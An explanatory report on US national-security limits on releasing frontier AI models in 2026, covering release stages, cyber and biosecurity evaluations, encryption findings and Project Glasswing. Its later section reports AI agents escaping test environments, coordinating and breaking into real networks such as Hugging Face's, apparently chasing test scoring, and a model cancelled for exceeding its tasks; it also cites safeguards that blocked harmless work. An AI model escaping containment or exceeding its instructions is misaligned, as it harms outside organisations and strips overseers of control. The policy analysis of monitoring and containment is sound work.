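# National-security limits on releasing frontier AI models, and their effect on US AI development

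## What does it mean to restrict the release of a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, the leading American ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company trains such a model by running a long computation on a very large number of chips. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, whether to a few selected users, paying customers or everyone.

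Restricting a model's release means delaying it, limiting who can use the model, or withdrawing access later. A developer can choose to do this, or a government can request or order it. All of this happened in the United States in 2026, mostly out of concern about models that can find and exploit software flaws. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), written by lawyers at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, explains that no single comprehensive federal statute governs how companies develop or deploy AI.

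### Four stages between the laboratory and the public

Every model starts in internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model it has not released. Staff test it, write code with it and use it in research on later models. The company can still shut the model down at this stage, since no customer depends on it. But it cannot undo a theft, because the thief keeps a copy of the weights. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights better. The company also cannot undo damage that a model does from inside the company. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and some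 hacked into real systems.

OpenAI's rules also cover unreleased models. A model reaches the company's Critical cybersecurity level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human involved. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at that level on 1 September 2026. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that the model was reaching business and professional subscribers three days later. A Critical rating therefore determines how OpenAI must guard a model but does not in itself prevent its release.

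Trusted access means releasing a model only to a vetted list of organisations. R&D World (2026) dates the practice among the leading companies to April 2026, when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to security partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber and also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, over biosecurity concerns. The developer can remove a partner from the list at any time, but the partner keeps what it has already learned. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, and those fixes would have remained if it had later lost access. A partner that found flaws without disclosing them would also have kept that knowledge.

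Who draws up the list is disputed. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations get the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same report, republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied this, saying that the White House does not provide approvals for releases by private companies.

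Public access over the internet is the usual form of commercial release. Customers reach the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets their own software send requests to the model). The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so it can tighten the safeguards, close a single account or switch the model off for everybody, as Anthropic did with its Fable 5 model on 12 June 2026. It cannot take back the model's past answers, the programs that customers wrote with them or any rival models that others trained on them. Most of the newest models are released this way. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November. One of the eight is open only to verified organisations, and customers cannot download any of them.

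An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. According to R&D World, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and V4 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek all appeared within roughly three weeks in April. A developer that regrets such a release can do little more than take down its own download page, so this is the only form of release that an order to the developer cannot end. Copies on other people's machines keep working without the developer's monitoring, and their owners can alter them, including their safeguards.

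### Safeguards, jailbreaks and distillation

A developer can offer the same model through trusted access and public access at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable is available to all users, with strong protections in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer of these protections, and organisations that want it must apply through a verification programme.

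The protections, called safeguards, are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to try to stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. Fable's filters are classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden ones. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they block requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), penetration testing (trial break-ins) and most biology research tasks. Another Anthropic model then answers in Fable's place.

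Filters of this kind also block legitimate users, because a firm testing its own network asks much the same questions as an intruder. Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and says the safeguards are just as robust. If both of the company's claims are true, the earlier version blocked a good deal of harmless work.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few forbidden tasks, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of them. Safeguards are what separate Fable from Mythos, so a universal jailbreak of Fable would give its finder something close to Mythos without any vetting. A narrow one might yield a single kind of answer, which an older model could perhaps have supplied as well. A report that a model has been jailbroken is therefore hard to judge without knowing which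 tasks the jailbreak opened up.

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. It requires many questions and replies but no break-in or copy of the weights, so ordinary public access can be enough. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that, by Anthropic's count in September, almost 200 million exchanges with Claude looked like distillation. The company attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has rejected suggestions that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation. Where distillation does take place, the timing of a restriction matters, because developers may already have copied part of the ability of a model that has been public for some months, and withdrawing the model will not undo that.

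### What a government might limit

Terms such as "pause" and "restriction" can refer to limits on training a model, using it internally, releasing it domestically, or allowing access to it from abroad.

Training comes before release, and Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the initial phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Johnson reports the six-week delay as applying to the release of a finished model, but the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and the Associated Press report in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, both apply it to pretraining. The two agencies are probably right, because the passage Johnson quotes describes the pause on releases as a separate decision that lasts until Anthropic has better filters against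 misuse.

Limits on internal use restrict what a developer can do with a finished model inside the company. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include such speed limits, along with risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

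In June, President Trump set up a federal review of domestic model releases under Executive Order 14409. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and short of formal licensing. A simple request can also limit a release. On 26 June, OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports. The model, GPT-5.6, launched publicly on 9 July, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

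Export controls govern access from abroad, but they can also cover the many foreign nationals who live in the United States. The directive that Anthropic received in June required it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, Americans included. A later federal rule on "remote access" restricts what companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo can compute on American chips, but not their use of American models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide those companies with significant computing power.

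A limit on one of the four need not affect the others. In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed to follow instructions and had acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). Cancelling the release did not by itself determine what OpenAI could do with the model internally. Similarly, a ban on sales does little for a government worried about theft of the weights. If the government is worried about criminals with subscriptions, a rule on training does little once the model exists.

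### The US bodies involved

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls and can require a licence before technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign person.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, sets the classified threshold of cyber capability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the executive order.
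- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and helps states and operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it has $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).
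- The White House directs the review and makes requests to companies. It finalised the framework for the review in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

Legislators may add to these powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California proposed measures in November that include emergency shutdowns, and that a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress.

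### April to December 2026

Press accounts from these months often use "Mythos" for two different models. Anthropic gave the first, Claude Mythos Preview, to its Glasswing partners in April. R&D World puts the number of partners at roughly 50, and TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) puts it at about 150. The Firefox repairs are evidence about this model. The legal dispute is about the second, Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June together with Fable 5. The government's directive concerned both June models.

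- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners only.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary federal review before release.
- **12 June:** Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the directive on foreign nationals.
- **26 June:** The government lets more than 100 US organisations and agencies use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6, until 9 July.
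- **30 June:** The government lifts its restrictions, except that Mythos 5 stays closed to non-US organisations.
- **Late September:** News breaks that OpenAI has dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **9–18 November:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Google three Gemini 4 models.
- **Start of December:** By its own decision, announced on 30 November, Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models, and it will begin pretraining its next one in January at the earliest.

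## Why might releasing a capable model endanger national security?

Governments and developers have given five main reasons why releasing a frontier model could endanger national security. The model could help people carry out cyber attacks, help them make biological or chemical weapons, strengthen a rival state, weaken the encryption that protects digital infrastructure, or cause damage by going beyond its instructions. For each reason to hold, the model must be capable of the harm, and releasing it must make that harm more likely than keeping it inside the company would. Most of the published evidence is about capability.

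### Cyber attack

Releasing a frontier model makes serious cyberattacks on companies and public services more likely if the model can break into computer networks with little human help, and if its safeguards fail to keep this ability from some people who would otherwise lack it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published evidence for the first premise. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the full attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed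 an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher results. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment.

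The Last Ones is an easier target than many real networks. It has no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and the test does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems.

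AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, has much stronger defences, including software that watches individual computers for attacks, and its designers did not plant a route in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, probably for the fastest run.

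Even on this range, no security team or other AI system responded to the intrusion. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, and AISI had switched off some Windows security features for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI calls the results a floor because a bigger budget or a human operator might improve them. That is fair for this network, but the results don't show how the models would do against a company with a good security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar point and added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

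OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real software before classing it at the Critical cybersecurity level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies for that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and sceptics have suspected developers of exaggerating such abilities.

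In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Anthropic's Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The paper explains that these benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws. The evidence of a jump in finding new flaws is weaker. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported far more vulnerabilities in April and May, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

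To use these abilities, attackers would have to get past the safeguards, which AISI had disabled for its Zero Energy tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can still try many times, but OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts, so a request that the model accepts may still fail.

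Attackers are already using AI in real intrusions. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools and automates much of a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Britain's NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims becoming better at recognising such attacks.

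The FBI's findings on ARTEX also support the strongest objection to this argument. ARTEX can run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. A limit on American releases would have left them with the tools they preferred. Capability tests therefore cannot establish whether a release endangers national security without an estimate of marginal risk, the danger that the release adds to what people can already do.

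A further objection is that attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected systems and missing basic protections. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. Better maintenance would help whichever model an attacker used. But the NCSC also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), which leaves organisations less time for that maintenance. ExecutiveGov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era* reports that the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform attack and defence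 within months.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Some people who want to make a biological or chemical weapon don't know how, and they might learn from a released model. A single successful attack could kill very many people, so even a small increase in the chance of one could justify limiting a model's release. But if would-be attackers mostly fail because they lack materials, equipment or practical skill, a model that answers questions well may add little to the risk.

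In the system card (safety document) it published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The warning is mainly about groups that already have money and laboratories, and it rests on the company's own judgement.

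The best experimental evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave some of their 153 participants access to language models and limited the rest to ordinary internet sources. In the group with the models, 5.2% completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6% in the other group. If the groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four and five people.

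In the trial, the models did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers, which supports the view that practical skill is a serious obstacle. But there were so few successes in either group that the models may still have provided a modest benefit. The models also dated from mid-2025, so they were well over a year older than those now on sale.

Anthropic's warning and the trial are compatible because they concern different people. A beginner may fail at lab work however good the advice is, while a trained team might need help with only one difficult step. The trial weakens the case for limits aimed at amateurs, but it provides little evidence about well-resourced groups. Those groups, however, are also the most likely to have their own experts.

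### Help to rival states

A rival state, usually China in this debate, could use an American model for espionage or military work, distil it into a cheaper model of its own, or steal its weights. Releasing the model to users in that country harms national security if release makes any of these easier and the rival's gain would weaken the United States.

There is some evidence that foreign states have used AI models in cyber operations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's Claude model. Booz Allen also cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026, but the reports do not show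 that these tools relied on an American model. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and nation-states use ARTEX. The security company CrowdStrike says that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used it to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. But the FBI's analysis of ARTEX suggests that these groups do most of their work with Chinese models. If so, cutting off American models would hinder them little, which is the main objection to the argument about direct use.

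The FBI's explanation for the preference weakens the objection somewhat. Attackers liked the DeepSeek models partly because they were cheap and partly because they had no noticeable safeguards against use in attacks. The safeguards on American models may therefore be driving some attackers away. Distillation could also make the Chinese alternatives better. Anthropic's count of nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, if its attribution to Chinese developers is right, suggests that they find American models worth copying, but it does not show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from those exchanges.

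A limit on foreign customers is also hard to enforce. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's security researchers recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys that give paying customers access to AI models. The thieves then used those keys to pay for the AI that searched for more. Amazon linked the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups connected to China. Someone using a key stolen from an American firm may look like an American customer, so checking nationality when an account is opened would not be enough.

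Theft of a model's weights is a separate problem, because it can happen before any release. Delaying a release protects the weights only if the release would be open-weight, which would let anyone download them.

### Weakened encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. Frontier models have recently solved several mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve. If a released model could find a fast way to solve one of the problems behind encryption, its users might be able to read private messages, impersonate trusted websites or get into systems that companies believed were secure.

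On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies jointly assessed that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The Paypers notes that the agencies did not say which systems were affected or set deadlines for replacing them.

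On the same day, the NSA issued separate, more strongly worded guidance for agencies that run national-security systems. It called the AI discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two statements can both be right, because the first is about what attackers can do now and the second also covers quantum computers that do not yet exist in a useful form. Adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a future breakthrough could expose today's secrets.

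*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that independent experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, though they still want businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. The agencies have kept the affected systems secret, so outsiders cannot check how serious the discoveries are. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal".

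Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Anthropic made its latest cryptographic findings with unreleased models, and that nobody could yet use the findings for a practical attack. A ban on release would not have prevented these discoveries, which seriously weakens them as an argument against release. A ban could stop customers from making similar discoveries, but only while it lasted and only if they could not make them with other models.

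The lasting remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. American and British officials hope to complete the change by the start of 2031. Delaying a model's release by a few weeks or months would cover only a small part of that period. In the meantime, the developers need to protect their unpublished findings from theft, since a working method would be valuable even to an attacker without access to the model.

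### Models that act outside their instructions

The first four arguments mostly involve somebody who wants to do harm or gain an advantage. In the fifth, a developer or customer gives a model a legitimate task, and the model tries to complete it by doing something nobody authorised. If the model is good at hacking, it might break into another organisation's systems. Releasing the model would put many more copies to work, so there would be more chances for this to happen.

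In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents found new vulnerabilities, got out of their test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

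Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July, in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In these cases the companies had told the models to attack something but had failed to confine them to the intended targets.

OpenAI later built a simulated version of the ExploitGym test with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that training can reduce the behaviour. But OpenAI modelled the test on a known incident, and a model that passes it may still misbehave in situations nobody has anticipated. OpenAI also cancelled the release of the later GPT-6.1 Astra after such behaviour, which is another reason for caution.

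The strongest objection to citing these incidents in support of release limits is that they happened during the developers' own testing. No outside customer was involved, so a rule against selling the models would not have prevented the incidents. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. If so, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been if customers had used them with those safeguards.

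For policy, this means that the rules would have to apply earlier, during training and testing. Such rules could require developers to:

- cut off test networks from the internet, and have somebody else check that the separation works;
- monitor agents while they run and be able to stop them at once;
- report break-ins quickly to the victims and to the government;
- apply stricter controls once a model reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not they plan to release it.

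OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the Hugging Face attack to the need for stronger safeguards at every stage of training, and the company paused some training while it improved its safeguards. A government review that examines only finished models before release would come too late to prevent such incidents. It could still help prevent similar behaviour after release by checking whether a model stays within its instructions and whether the developer can detect when it does not.

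### Whom should a limit cover?

The cyber and biological arguments support limits on everyone, including Americans, because a criminal or terrorist can be a US citizen and a foreign attacker can use a stolen American account. Neither argument requires a complete ban. A developer can instead treat the public and vetted users differently, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The evidence is considerably stronger for cyber attacks than for biological weapons. For biological weapons, there is better evidence that models help well-resourced groups than that they help beginners.

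Only the argument about rival states supports restricting access for foreigners alone, and only to address use and distillation of the model. Even then, a rule based on nationality would exclude many people with no connection to a rival government, and it would miss those who conceal themselves by using someone else's account. The risk of stolen weights calls for better security at the developer, whoever its customers are.

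The encryption findings and the incidents during testing support neither kind of limit on their own. Governments and companies can respond to the encryption findings by replacing vulnerable encryption and guarding unpublished methods, and to the incidents by controlling how developers test their models. Either could become a reason to limit release for all users if a particular model could break encryption in practice, or kept attacking outside systems with its public safeguards switched on.

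## Does holding a model back reduce the danger?

Limiting the release of a dangerous model reduces the danger only if attackers cannot get similar help from another tool. The size of the reduction then depends on what defenders do with the extra time. Almost all the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where developers have let some defenders use new models before releasing them to the public.

### Marginal risk and the defenders' head start

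Marginal risk, the danger that a release adds, became a common term in AI policy through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). They argued that a risk assessment should compare a model with existing technology, such as web search, and take existing defences into account. For example, releasing a model that can write an exploit for a particular flaw adds little danger if a free model can already write the same exploit, but may add a great deal if no other tool can. Marginal risk also falls as rivals catch up, so a limit that makes sense when it is imposed may be pointless months later.

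The defenders' head start is the time defenders have to use or prepare for a new capability before attackers get it. The software industry has long given defenders a head start on individual flaws. By convention, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits 90 days before publishing it. If the maker produces a patch (an update that repairs the flaw) sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that this gives users time to update before attackers can exploit the flaw. Holding back a model applies the same idea to all the flaws the model could find.

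A delay works best under three conditions:

- Attackers have no equally good tool. If they do, the delay only keeps the new model from everyone else.
- Defenders get access first. If nobody outside the company can use the model, they get a warning but no help.
- Defenders can act within the delay. For a software flaw, this means finding it, writing a patch and installing the patch on the machines that need it.

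If attackers have no equally capable tool but defenders do nothing while the model is held back, the limit only delays the harm. A few months without attacks have some value, but a patch installed during that time keeps protecting the system after the limit ends.

### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, a new model finds a flaw in a program that many companies use. A patch is ready on the first day, and owners patch half of the remaining exposed systems every 30 days. After *t* days, the exposed share is (1/2)^(*t*/30). Holding the model back for 30 days therefore halves the exposure, and holding it back for 90 days cuts it to 12.5%. But if a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions on day 15, owners have patched only 29% of the systems by then, and the other 71% are open to attack even if the first developer keeps waiting.

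The table shows how the result changes if the patch takes two weeks to write, or if owners install it half as fast. Two weeks is Anthropic's figure for the average time to write a patch for a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview, and it doesn't include installation.

| Attackers get an equal tool after | Systems patched: patch ready at once, half the rest every 30 days | Systems patched: patch takes 14 days to write, half the rest every 30 days | Systems patched: patch ready at once, half the rest every 60 days |
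|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 29% | 2% | 16% |
| 30 days | 50% | 31% | 29% |
| 90 days | 87.5% | 83% | 65% |
| 120 days | 94% | 91% | 75% |

The time it takes to write a patch matters most when the delay is short. If the delay is 15 days, writing the patch uses up nearly all of the head start.

A longer delay also doesn't help with systems that stay unpatched, which the formula doesn't account for. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and the gateways that staff use to connect from home. Organisations took a median of 32 days to fix these flaws, close to the pace in the example, but completely fixed only about 54% of them within the year. If the systems in the example followed that pattern, at least 46% would still be exposed after 90 days, rather than 12.5%, and about 46% would remain exposed at the end of the year. Some of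 the reasons are practical. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a patch first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime.

Publishing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can study what it changed and work out the flaw. Anthropic tested this with Mythos Preview. The model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each Windows exploit took under six hours. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company switched off their safeguards.

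Real attackers also move quickly. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in a program called Marimo less than ten hours after disclosure.

Attackers may not need the strongest model to exploit flaws that already have a public fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that were public in the source code but had not yet reached users. Holding back an American model does little for people who are slow to install a public patch, since attackers can already exploit some of these flaws with a weaker model. The head start helps most before the patch appears. It also helps more when a company runs its software on its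 own servers, because the company can install the fix without waiting for customers.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the main test so far of giving defenders a model first. Its first partners, about 50 by 22 May, build or maintain widely used software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the number grew in the following months, which probably explains why some press counts are higher.

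Within about a month, the partners had reported more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered serious, meaning of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview accounts for only part of that increase, because Mozilla's engineers had also become much better at steering the models and filtering out useless results, according to the company's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

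Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. The counts below cover different software and stages of checking, so they do not form a single series.

| What the count covers | Flaws | Who counted | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' software, May | over 10,000 serious | the partners, through Anthropic | no total |
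| Open-source projects, May | 530 serious, reported to maintainers | Anthropic, outside security firms and maintainers | 75 |
| Partners' software and Anthropic's scans, October | about 134,500 of all severities | 33 organisations in a survey, and Anthropic | over 9,300 patches |
| Open-source projects, November | 37,966 of all severities, most not yet public | VulnCheck, from Anthropic's ledger | 217 |

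CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* lists 129,000 verified flaws for the partners and 5,500 for Anthropic's own scans, with more than 33,000 serious flaws in all. There was about one patch for every 14 flaws, although a single patch can fix several. The October figures come from Anthropic, which believes the true number of flaws is at least five times higher because so few partners answered the survey.

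The November count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed the project since April. He found that Anthropic's ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes, and he called this a staggering failure.

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Garrity himself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic's work. Two months earlier, Garrity (2026) had noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the company's dashboard listed 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202. He also found that fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer, so maintainers could hardly have fixed the rest. But even 442 fixes would be only about 1% of the findings.

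The delay comes largely from people having to check each finding, report it and write a patch. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. In the first three weeks of a product called Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 was already available to the public, so these companies made a good deal of progress without a restricted model.

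It is also unclear how many of the flaws matter. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. Garrity later compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner, which sends findings without human review. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims because the company won't release the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

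Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, as far as VulnCheck can tell. Garrity sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but defenders may have repaired the flaws in time, or attackers may have had easier targets. The project cannot show how many attacks the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been open to everyone in April.

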